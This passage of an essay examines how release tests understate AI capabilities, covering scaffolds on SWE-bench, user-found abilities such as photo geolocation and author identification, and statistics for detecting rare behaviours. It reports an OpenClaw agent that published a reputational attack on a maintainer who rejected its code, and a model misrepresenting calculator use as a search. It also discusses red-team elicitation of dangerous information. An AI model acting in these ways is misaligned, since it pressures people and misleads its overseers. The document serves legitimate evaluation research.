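The most useful series of scores uses the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023, tested on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems. The first scaffold only searched for files that seemed relevant, put them in the prompt and had the model write a fix in one attempt. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues let the same model work in a loop, using an ordinary command line to look through the code, make a change and run it. They then replaced the command line with tools designed for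 a language model, including a file viewer that shows a limited number of lines at a time and an editor that rejects changes containing syntax errors. In June 2024 another team published CodeR, which assigns copies of the model to separate jobs such as reproducing the fault, locating it, editing the code and checking the result.

| Published | Scaffold around the same GPT-4 Turbo | Faults repaired |
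|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | File search, then a single answer | 2.7% |
| May 2024 | Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% |
| April 2024 | SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| June 2024 | CodeR | 28.3% |

The model repaired 8 faults with the first method and 85 with the last, so the elicitation gap s(e₁) − s(e₀) is nearly 26 percentage points. Outsiders reached the higher score about seven months after the model's release, without changing its parameters.

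Part of the rise may be specific to the benchmark. The 300 problems were public, so people could tune their scaffolds to them. Some of the official fixes may also have been in the models' training data. That can't easily explain the difference between scaffolds, since the model's training data was the same in every case, although a better scaffold might help it use a fix it had partly memorized. The 2.7% starting point is also very low. ARC had already used a loop in its trial, so the fairer comparison for a careful tester is the rise from 11.0% to 28.3%, which is still an increase by a factor of about two and a half.

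The figures for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, are harder to interpret because they come from different versions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a SWE-bench score of 19%, obtained with "the best available post-training and public scaffolds at the time". In August, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported 33.2% with a scaffold called Agentless. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that human reviewers had checked, after OpenAI found that some of the originals were unclear or had faulty tests. GPT-4o with the best open-source scaffold had scored 16% on the original set, so removing bad problems accounts for much of the apparent improvement.

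Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing possible repairs and testing them. GPT-4o did better on these problems when a person had planned the procedure in advance, although Auto-GPT had encouraged the idea that a model would do more if it could decide everything for itself.

In a seemingly more reassuring result from the same system card, GPT-4o completed none of the autonomous replication tasks in 100 trials, although it managed some of the steps. If the trials were independent and equally difficult, a success rate above about 3% would be unlikely, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But this calculation applies only to the scaffold OpenAI used. The partial successes may be more informative, since a model that completes most of the steps is closer to completing the task than one that fails at the first.

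By late October 2026 OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from its API, so outsiders can no longer test whether a scaffold built today would draw still more capabilities from it.

### When the model needs less help

Some scaffolds stayed simple as agents improved. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line program, had scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified. It was slightly shorter than BabyAGI, but the models it ran were far better at using tools and recovering from mistakes. As with step-by-step reasoning, developers had begun training models to do what had once required users' own prompts and programs.

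A strong model can do well in a plain loop and still do better with a good scaffold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, found in an analysis of SWE-bench Verified that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw abilities do.

Comparing models also conflicts in practice with finding out the most that one of them can do. A fair comparison puts every model in the same scaffold, but that scaffold may suit some models badly. SWE-bench therefore keeps one ranking that runs every model in the same minimal agent and another that accepts any system people build. The second is closer to what a safety tester needs, because users will choose whatever works best for them.

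Even specialist testers can miss capabilities. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the organisation significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, so its earlier scores may have understated what the same models could do. OpenAI stopped recommending the benchmark that month because, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the benchmark had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had appeared in training data. Scores from 2024 can still show how scaffolds changed a fixed model's performance, but a high score from a 2026 model on the same problems is weak evidence of the model's ability.

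### OpenClaw and personal agents

By early 2026 the successors of Auto-GPT had moved from demonstrations into daily use. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published an open-source personal agent in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it became widely known as OpenClaw a few months later. It runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The user chooses which company's model to connect. OpenClaw can read and send email, manage files and control a browser. It keeps notes between sessions, and a timer can start it periodically to look for tasks.

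The 2023 loop had a version of each of these parts. But the model now usually completes the tasks, and many users leave the agent running with access to their real accounts. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site intended for such agents, where they exchanged advice and speculated about their own nature. People could steer what their agents posted, so the more dramatic conversations are poor evidence of what the models would do unprompted.

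In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to get him to accept the code by damaging his reputation.

It was predictable that a leading model could research a person or write an angry article, but the situation was new. A typical release test gives a model a defined task in an isolated environment and stops when the task is over. An OpenClaw agent may have a personality written by its owner, weeks of accumulated notes, messages from strangers and no fixed end to its work. Developers test some of these conditions, such as whether a model obeys hostile instructions hidden in a web page, but testing every combination that thousands of owners will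 create is much harder. The Matplotlib case is therefore better evidence of untested conditions than of a hidden capability. The SWE-bench scores are stronger evidence of how far tests understate ability.

### Whether release tests use good enough scaffolds

The large developers are now well placed to test their models' coding abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so their testers can start from scaffolds that many users consider among the best available. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with the best public scaffolds, which was a reasonable standard for 2024. Tests of personal agents probably resemble real use less closely, because each owner adds different tools, notes and accounts.

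Outside testers may have only limited access to a model. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary on Anthropic's 2024 model of that name, inferred from the company's model card that the UK's AI Safety Institute had received only shallow access before release. It warned that a tester with such access could miss a dangerous ability that users would later find with more time and newer techniques. The inference rested on what Anthropic had left out, so it may have been wrong, but testers in the GPT-4 trial had faced the same kind of restriction.

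A release test can use the best scaffold available and still become outdated, as happened within months with GPT-4 Turbo. METR (2024) therefore recommended adding a safety margin for later post-training enhancements, and ran experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents to estimate how large it should be. In her 2023 interview, Barnes proposed giving auditors a fixed budget to improve a model and add tools before testing it. She saw that this would become difficult if public scaffolds improved quickly, since a model's abilities might change greatly within a year even if its developer did nothing. She wanted developers to predict how much their models would gain from such improvements, and to face more frequent tests if the predictions were too low.

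## Other abilities users found, and why tests had missed them

Barnes's proposed budget would help auditors who already know which ability to look for and how to ask for it. Users have also found abilities that people had previously looked for in the wrong format, that testers had not thought of, that a developer had described as limited, or that nobody had tried hard enough to find.

### Chess in game notation

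OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023 to replace its older text-completion models. On 18 September, Grant Slatton (2023), a software engineer, reported on Twitter that the model played chess at about 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. It easily beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting he estimated at 1700, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 200 points below an opponent should score about 24%, so a respectable loss at 2000 fits his estimate.

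Slatton had earlier reported that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had hoped for a rating of about 1000. He gave the model detailed prompts and descriptions of the board, and tried chain-of-thought prompting, which had greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic. GPT-4 still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

The new model needed much less help. Chess databases store a game as a list of moves, such as 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, and a completion model continues whatever text it receives. If that text is the start of a game, a likely continuation is a move a competent player would make. A chat model receives the same moves inside a conversation and replies as an assistant, but chess games don't usually appear in that form in its training data.

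In December 2023, OpenAI researchers disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games in this notation, but only games with players rated 1800 or higher. Willison (2024), who quotes the disclosure, thinks such data explains why no other company's models had shown any talent for chess.

In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher checked Slatton's claim by having the model play hundreds of games against engines of different strengths. He put the model's rating at about 1750, close to Slatton's figure, but found illegal moves in 16% of the games. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini connected the model to the chess site Lichess so that anyone could play it. It could beat Carlini but lost to one of his colleagues.

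It is less certain that the format made the difference, because Slatton had also changed the model. In November 2024 a blogger called Dynomight played a range of models against Stockfish at its lowest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. Dynomight suggested that training a model for conversation might destroy its ability to play chess, or that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained on more chess games.

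Later experiments changed only the prompt. According to Willison, showing a model three examples of positions with valid replies greatly improved its play. Having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one also helped. So format accounts for at least part of the difference. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt* noticed that ChatGPT also handled a board drawn in Unicode symbols badly, and guessed that its training text contained many lists of moves but few diagrams. If so, Slatton's descriptions of the board may have helped GPT-4 less than they would have helped a person.

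### Recognising an author

Chess is an obvious thing to test, but few people thought to ask whether a model could tell who was writing to it.

OpenAI gave some researchers access to GPT-4's base model, the version that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. By early 2024, stories were circulating that this model could identify people from their writing. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing assistant, and it identified him from the draft. A programmer gave it two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link containing her name. These stories are secondhand and don't include a count of wrong guesses.

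A base model continues a text as its author would, so any clue to the author's identity helps it predict the next word. Training a model as an assistant tends to make it reluctant to guess who the author is. Most tests also give the trained assistant a specified task, so a tester could run hundreds of them without giving the model a reason to name the person typing. OpenAI had come fairly close to anticipating this ability in its GPT-4 system card, where it warned that people might use the model with outside data to try to identify individuals. But its examples involved information such as phone numbers and email addresses, not prose style.

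The journalist Kelsey Piper tested the ability in April 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, and described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude named Piper as the most likely author of 125 words from an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both of whom also write about politics and ideas. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. ChatGPT also identified her from the review and the essay.

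As a precaution, Piper turned off the model's memory and used a private browsing mode. She also got the same answer for the column through the API and on a friend's computer. The model's explanations didn't help, because many of them were nonsense. One was that effective altruists famously love the film she had reviewed.

Piper's tests show how often Claude names her when she is the author, but not how often it names her when someone else is. A guess of "Piper" is strong evidence only if the first rate is many times the second. A model that named her for every thoughtful essay would have passed all her tests, but its guesses would have been useless for identifying anyone.

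Some evidence suggests that f is not negligible. When Piper gave Claude messages by a close friend who has little public writing, it guessed two other members of the same Discord channel, including Piper, instead of the friend. One reader suggested that the model had learned from earlier posts that Piper plays this guessing game, which would make her a good guess whenever someone asks. Another reader at first got other names and found that Claude was taking them from a list of favourite writers in the account settings. After deleting the list, the reader repeatedly got Piper.

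Piper thinks the danger is currently greatest for people who have published a lot under their own names, and that friends pick up each other's writing habits. This is plausible, but her evidence is a handful of passages by one prolific writer and a few friends. A proper check would use passages by many authors, including some the model has never read, and count how often it names the wrong author.

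### Locating a photograph

OpenAI knew that its model could work out where a photograph was taken well before users made the ability famous. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published that September with the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images, describes tests of whether the model could name the city in a photograph. The company warned that people could use the ability to find someone who didn't want to be found. It added that the model usually could not narrow a location down further than a city, so people were less likely to be able to find someone's precise location with the model alone.

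OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, nearly nineteen months later. In the system card, OpenAI (2025) explained that o3 could crop and transform images, search the web and run code while it reasoned. The card's section on the known risks of image input covers two tests, one on identifying people and the other on drawing unfounded conclusions from pictures, such as what job someone has.

Soon after o3's release, users were asking it where their photographs had been taken. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), published two days after the release, reports five correct answers out of eight. It also mentions the worry that someone could use the tool to find a person from an Instagram story. In response to questions from TechCrunch, OpenAI pointed to the models' new visual reasoning.

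Piper also gave o3 a picture of an ordinary-looking beach, and it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reproduces her very long prompt, which tells the model to list what it can see before interpreting it, choose five candidate regions, and try to disprove the leading one before answering. Piper said the prompt improved o3's performance significantly.

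Sceptics suspected that o3 was reading location data hidden in the image file or remembering where Piper lived. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used her prompt on increasingly difficult pictures. One came from Google Street View and the others were his own unpublished photographs. He removed the hidden data by copying screenshots, and flipped the main five pictures horizontally to make them harder to match.

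| Picture | True location | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | Right region, about 110 miles out |
| Rocks and an invented flag | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Correct |
| College dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, as a typical example |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of a brown river | Mekong, Thailand | Ganges, India |
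| Suburban house | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

The Nepal result is hard to explain as cheating or luck. But o3 did worse on an ordinary house than on an empty plain, so nobody could have predicted its accuracy from the beach alone. In the game GeoGuessr, players guess where Street View images were taken. Sam Patterson, a highly rated player, compared himself with o3 over five rounds. Willison (2025) reports that o3 guessed better in only two rounds but narrowly won on total score. Patterson also planted false coordinates in some image files, and o3 noticed that they didn't match the scenery. Alexander objected that Patterson hadn't used Piper's prompt and that many of his pictures were too easy.

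Larger studies confirmed that the ability was general. *Doxing via the Lens* (2025) tested 13 models and found that most were better than non-expert humans at identifying where images were taken. *Not Where You Think* (2026) used pictures without hidden data, famous landmarks or direct signs of location, and had the models extract visual clues before narrowing down the location. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.71% of the images within 1 kilometre of the correct location and 58.48% within 25 kilometres. The figures for GPT-5-mini were 16.95% and 48.38%.

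Locating one in four photographs to within a kilometre is far more precise than naming the city. OpenAI's 2023 statement may still have been accurate for GPT-4V, since the later figures come from different models. Checking this would require running GPT-4V with a prompt like Piper's. The statement was mainly a poor guide to later models, because a reader of the 2023 card would have known that OpenAI's models could locate photographs but would have underestimated how precisely o3 could do it.

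### Open problems in mathematics

In the mathematics case, everyone knew what to test and how to state the task. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand questions scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023, marking each as open or solved.

The site's label "open" meant roughly that at least one professional had searched for a published solution and not found one, according to the chapter by Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). A problem labeled open could therefore already have been solved. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5 to search the literature and found forgotten solutions to several of them. This was useful, but finding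 an existing solution is a different ability from proving something new.

Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, two friends in their early twenties, thought the newest models could do more. Barreto was a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had dropped out of college. In December 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, they began giving it batches of open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes their methods. GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to prompt it by what Barreto called "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". Price then in effect ran a scaffold by hand, giving each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check and repeating the process until the argument seemed to work.

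In their first announcement, on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and described it as, to the best of their knowledge, the first fully autonomous solution by a language model of an Erdős problem that humans had not resolved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second of its kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully. A solution to Problem 397 also turned out not to be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the problem had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both of the model's proofs may still have been valid.

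The solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, held up better. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Barreto announced a proof on 4 January 2026, but people on the forum decided that Erdős had meant a different version of the question. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to that version. On 6 January Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, turned the new argument into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", although people had proved similar results by similar methods.

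The more important result came in April, when Price gave Problem 1196 to GPT-5.4 Pro. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he used a single prompt and didn't know the problem's history. It concerns primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Erdős measured the size of such a set A by the sum

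f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a),

taken over every number a in A. In 1966 Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in A is at least x, the largest possible value of f(A) approaches 1 as x grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, gave a limit of about 1.399.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, confirmed the conjecture and explained the method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). The method follows a random path from a number n down through its divisors. At each step the path moves from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, for example, q can be 2, 3 or 4. The corresponding values of Λ are log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12, so the probabilities add up to 1.

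Each number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so the path can meet a primitive set at most once. Alexeev and colleagues give the possible paths a total weight only slightly greater than 1, distributed so that the paths through each number a have a combined weight of about 1/(a log a). Because no path counts twice, f(A) cannot exceed the total weight. They obtain a bound of 1 + O(1/log x), so the excess over 1 shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log x.

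An autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the initial proof, and Math Inc. later formalised a version in Lean. Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. Tao thought the people who had tried the problem before had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been less impressed by AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems, told Nature that this one was "reasonably interesting".

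Bloom was surprised that most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several startups were interested in the problems. Then, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a much better-known problem.

Lack of effort explains part of the delay, and the work of checking answers probably explains some of the rest. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems listed as open. It solved four and found old solutions to nine more. But *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that of 200 candidate solutions the team graded, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct", and someone had to read the other 187 too. Price could instead post an answer and let Barreto and other mathematicians find the errors.

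In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 of the hardest and most interesting open conjectures, with up to $300 to spend per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. The whole effort cost more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. A company that had stopped after the first round would have missed three conjectures its model could solve, though it would have been right to expect the model to fail on most of the list.

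### Successes without a denominator

A confirmed find proves that a model has an ability and often reveals why earlier attempts failed. Slatton's two chess reports suggest that the format was the problem, and Price's single prompt shows that some problems took little effort to solve. But these cases don't show how often tests miss abilities, because people rarely hear about the attempts that fail.

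In January 2026, Tao described this bias in reports about AI and mathematics. People who try a model on an open problem and fail have little reason to announce it, and failures are less likely to spread on social media. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announcements of success "a numerator without a denominator" because they leave out the number of attempts. Tao recommended a site where Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording both successes and failures on the Erdős problems. He wrote that the true success rate was only about one or two per cent, mostly on the easier problems. With more than 600 problems still open, that was enough to produce a steady supply of impressive news.

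Discoveries about released models suffer from the same bias. Nobody counts the users who looked for a hidden ability and found nothing, and nobody writes an article when a developer reports that a model can't do something and a year of use gives no reason to doubt it. We therefore don't know how often users' searches succeed or how often developers' reports are wrong. Four overturned reports would be alarming if developers had published only ten, but not if they had published ten thousand.

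There is also a bias toward underreporting, because someone who can use a model to identify anonymous critics from their writing, or to find a stranger's house from a holiday photo, may prefer to keep quiet about it.

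## Theory: why many users find more than a test team

Nobody knows how many users search for hidden abilities in vain, but probability theory can still show how much the number of users matters. Suppose a model shows some behaviour in a fixed fraction p of conversations, and that one conversation has no effect on the next. The chance that a given conversation doesn't show the behaviour is 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of n conversations does is

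1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a team that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Over a million conversations, the chance exceeds 99.99%. A service with ten million conversations a day reaches that number in less than two and a half hours, so its users would almost certainly encounter the behaviour on the first day, even if they were no more skilled than the testers and were not looking for it.

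### What a clean test rules out

A team that doesn't see the behaviour in n tests can still put an upper limit on p. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which the team would have a 5% chance of seeing nothing. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 10,000 conversations without a sighting, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 10,000. At ten million conversations a day, that would allow up to 3,000 cases a day. To lower the limit to one case a day, the team would need 30 million conversations without a sighting. Engineers met this problem long before language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini for the finding that demonstrating a very small probability of failure takes a very large number of trials.

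Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result, meaning one with no harmful replies, provides about a model. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. A model that gives harmful replies to 1% of such prompts is about 14 times less likely to get a clean result on AdvBench than one that does so for 0.5%, so a clean result is good evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the two models are almost equally likely to get a clean result, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

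Before some releases, OpenAI now replays real conversations with the new model, which allows much larger samples. But OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at behaviours that occur in about one message in 200,000. A behaviour that rare would still occur about 50 times a day among ten million daily messages.

The rule of three also covers only one behaviour, which the tester must name in advance. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with the harder case, familiar from drug safety and engineering, of many possible events that haven't happened yet. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of behaviours. For 1,000 behaviours and 10,000 clean conversations, the limit on each rises only from 3 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. But testers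 still have to list the behaviours, and the abilities that users discover tend not to be on the list.

### Forecasting from a small test

Among a thousand failed attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a model, some came closer to working than others, even though the failures look much the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to predict behaviour that the test never produced.

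Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour, which can be tiny without being zero. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, testers can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the sentence to appear. Most of the danger after release comes from the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour, so they estimate how the highest elicitation probability grows as people try more queries.

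For this they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and assume that the highest scores follow a pattern called a Gumbel tail, in which the top score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

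In a made-up example, the best of 100 queries works once in 10⁸ attempts and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, and on a Gumbel tail it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The best of 10,000 queries should then work once in 10² attempts, and the best of 100,000 about once in ten. Someone who tried each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly have seen none of them work.

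Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated queries asking for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of the misuse forecasts. Across all their forecasts of the single most effective query, they came that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A low forecast gives a developer false confidence. A tenfold error is large, but a developer who would otherwise assume the risk was zero can still learn a lot from such a forecast.

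Other techniques get more out of each test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, then weights each sampled reply to correct for the alteration. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful reply about 95% of the time. But each estimate is for a particular query, which someone still has to think of.

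Jones and colleagues similarly assume, on a larger scale, that people will ask the same kinds of question after release as testers asked before it, only more of them. Their experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold, and they expect the trend to continue beyond that. They didn't study what happens when the questions change, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may put it to new uses.

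### When a method spreads

Users do change their questions. They search for prompts that work, copy one another and invent tasks that nobody has tried, so p depends on what people are doing as well as on the model. Let u(e) be the share of conversations that use method e, and let s(e), as before, be the model's score with that method, here its rate of success. Then

p = Σ u(e) · s(e),

where the sum runs over every method in use.

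If a prompt elicits an ability half the time but appears in only one conversation in a million, the model will show the ability about five times a day at ten million conversations a day. If someone posts the prompt online and its share rises to one conversation in a thousand, the model will show the ability 5,000 times a day, although the model has not changed. A test based on last month's conversations would have measured the old rate correctly but underestimated the new one by a factor of a thousand. If nobody had yet thought of the prompt, u(e) would have been zero, and a sample of any size would have missed it.

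The best data on how fast ordinary use changes come from OpenAI's replayed conversations, and they are fairly reassuring. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the largest error in the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error arose because the replay set-up didn't match the real service closely enough. If it had matched perfectly, changes in what people asked would have put the forecast off by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category.

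That result covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, across a series of fairly similar models. It is weak evidence about new prompting tricks or scaffolds, and the paper warns against relying on it when a model gains a major new way of acting. The typical change in misbehaviour rates during one deployment was also larger than the typical change from one deployment to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions.

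Testers can search too, and a skilled search gives far more evidence than a passive sample. Kaur considers a team that would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and an acceptable one only once in ten. If the team tries once and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts without a harmful reply, if the dangerous model gave one to every 1,000 prompts on average and the acceptable model one to every 2,000. These numbers are invented, however, and a real team would struggle to estimate its own, because it can measure how often it finds known weaknesses but not how often it would find a kind that nobody has thought of.

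Here a crowd has an advantage even if it has no more conversations with the model than the test team does. Suppose each person has a 3% chance of thinking of the right method, independently of everyone else. Twenty testers then have a 46% chance of finding it, and a thousand users are almost certain to. If the twenty testers trained in the same field and read the same papers, their guesses will overlap, and their joint chance could be much closer to 3%. Users copy one another too, but they have more varied starting points, such as the fantasy game that people were playing when they found step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3.

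More attempts can sometimes make up for less skill, too. In one comparison by Jones and colleagues, a cheap model wrote ten times as many attacks as a better, more expensive model on the same budget, and its best attack was more effective.

### Testing as species discovery

The formulas so far describe a search for one behaviour at a time. Users are more like naturalists in a rainforest, who record whatever they come across and don't know how many species there are.

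Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, built on this comparison by applying ecologists' statistics to fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which one program feeds another many automatically generated inputs to see whether it fails. Each input corresponds to a captured insect. Its species is how the tested program responds, such as which path the program takes through its code and whether it crashes. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already found contain almost all the available information about the species still missing.

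The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, turns this idea into a number. If f₁ species have appeared exactly once in n observations, the probability that the next observation will be of a new species is about

f₁/n.

Suppose a team sorts 1,000 test conversations by what the model did in them, and 20 kinds of behaviour appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is 20/1,000, or 2%, so the team should expect something new about once in the next 50 conversations. This is because a conversation picked at random from the 1,000 would have been new to someone who had seen the other 999 only if its kind appeared just once, which is true of 20 of them.

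Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. The fuzzer found no crashes, and the standard display gave no good indication of whether to continue.

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in ten million |

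An undiscovered crash would count as a new species, so the last column is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes such a crash. A long search that finds no crashes is therefore still useful, and it becomes more useful as the number of species seen only once falls.

The estimate is less exact than it looks when the sample is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that on average it exceeds the true figure by no more than 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but that the guarantee for any single sample is much weaker. With 10,000 observations, we can be 95% confident only that the estimate is within about five percentage points of the true figure. That is enough to show that a search has barely started, but not to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.

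In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of the method to estimate how much language models know. They asked each model for 20 theorems at a time, repeated the request 30,000 times, and used the number of rarely mentioned theorems to estimate how many more would eventually appear. GPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems and GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868, but the estimated totals were 1,189 and 1,064, so GPT-4o appeared to know more theorems even though it had named fewer. Li and colleagues write that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. More than half of the estimates in their main table are above 50%, so the typical shortfall may be smaller than that.

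Böhme states that all such estimates apply only to the fuzzer's own search space, meaning the inputs it can generate from its starting files. A test team's estimate likewise covers only what the team would find by continuing to test in the same way. If every tester had asked GPT-3 for immediate answers, they could not have learned from any count of unusual answers what it could do when it showed its working.

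Forecasts can also fail when a search builds on its own discoveries. Ten minutes into one run, the fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted 71.7% at fifteen minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The fuzzer makes new inputs by altering earlier ones that did something interesting, and one of those had evidently led to a large part of the program that it hadn't reached before. Users also build on earlier discoveries when they improve on each other's prompts.

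### The rising cost of each new find

The effort needed to find more of what is left grows quickly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied almost 300 open-source programs and found that twice as many machines could find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the original time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps doubling it.

The sampling formula suggests why. A search of n inputs finds most species that occur more often than once in n inputs and misses most of the rarer ones. If each tenfold range of frequency, such as one in a million to one in ten million, contains about the same number of species, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs will add about the same number of finds.

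This means a test team is unlikely to match its users by working a little harder, but it also limits what a crowd can gain from numbers alone. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million and finds five critical ones. After Google fixes those, an attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for the same length of time would find at most five more. By this reasoning, if users only repeated the testers' work a hundred times over, they would discover about as much as the testers did with their own last hundredfold increase in effort.

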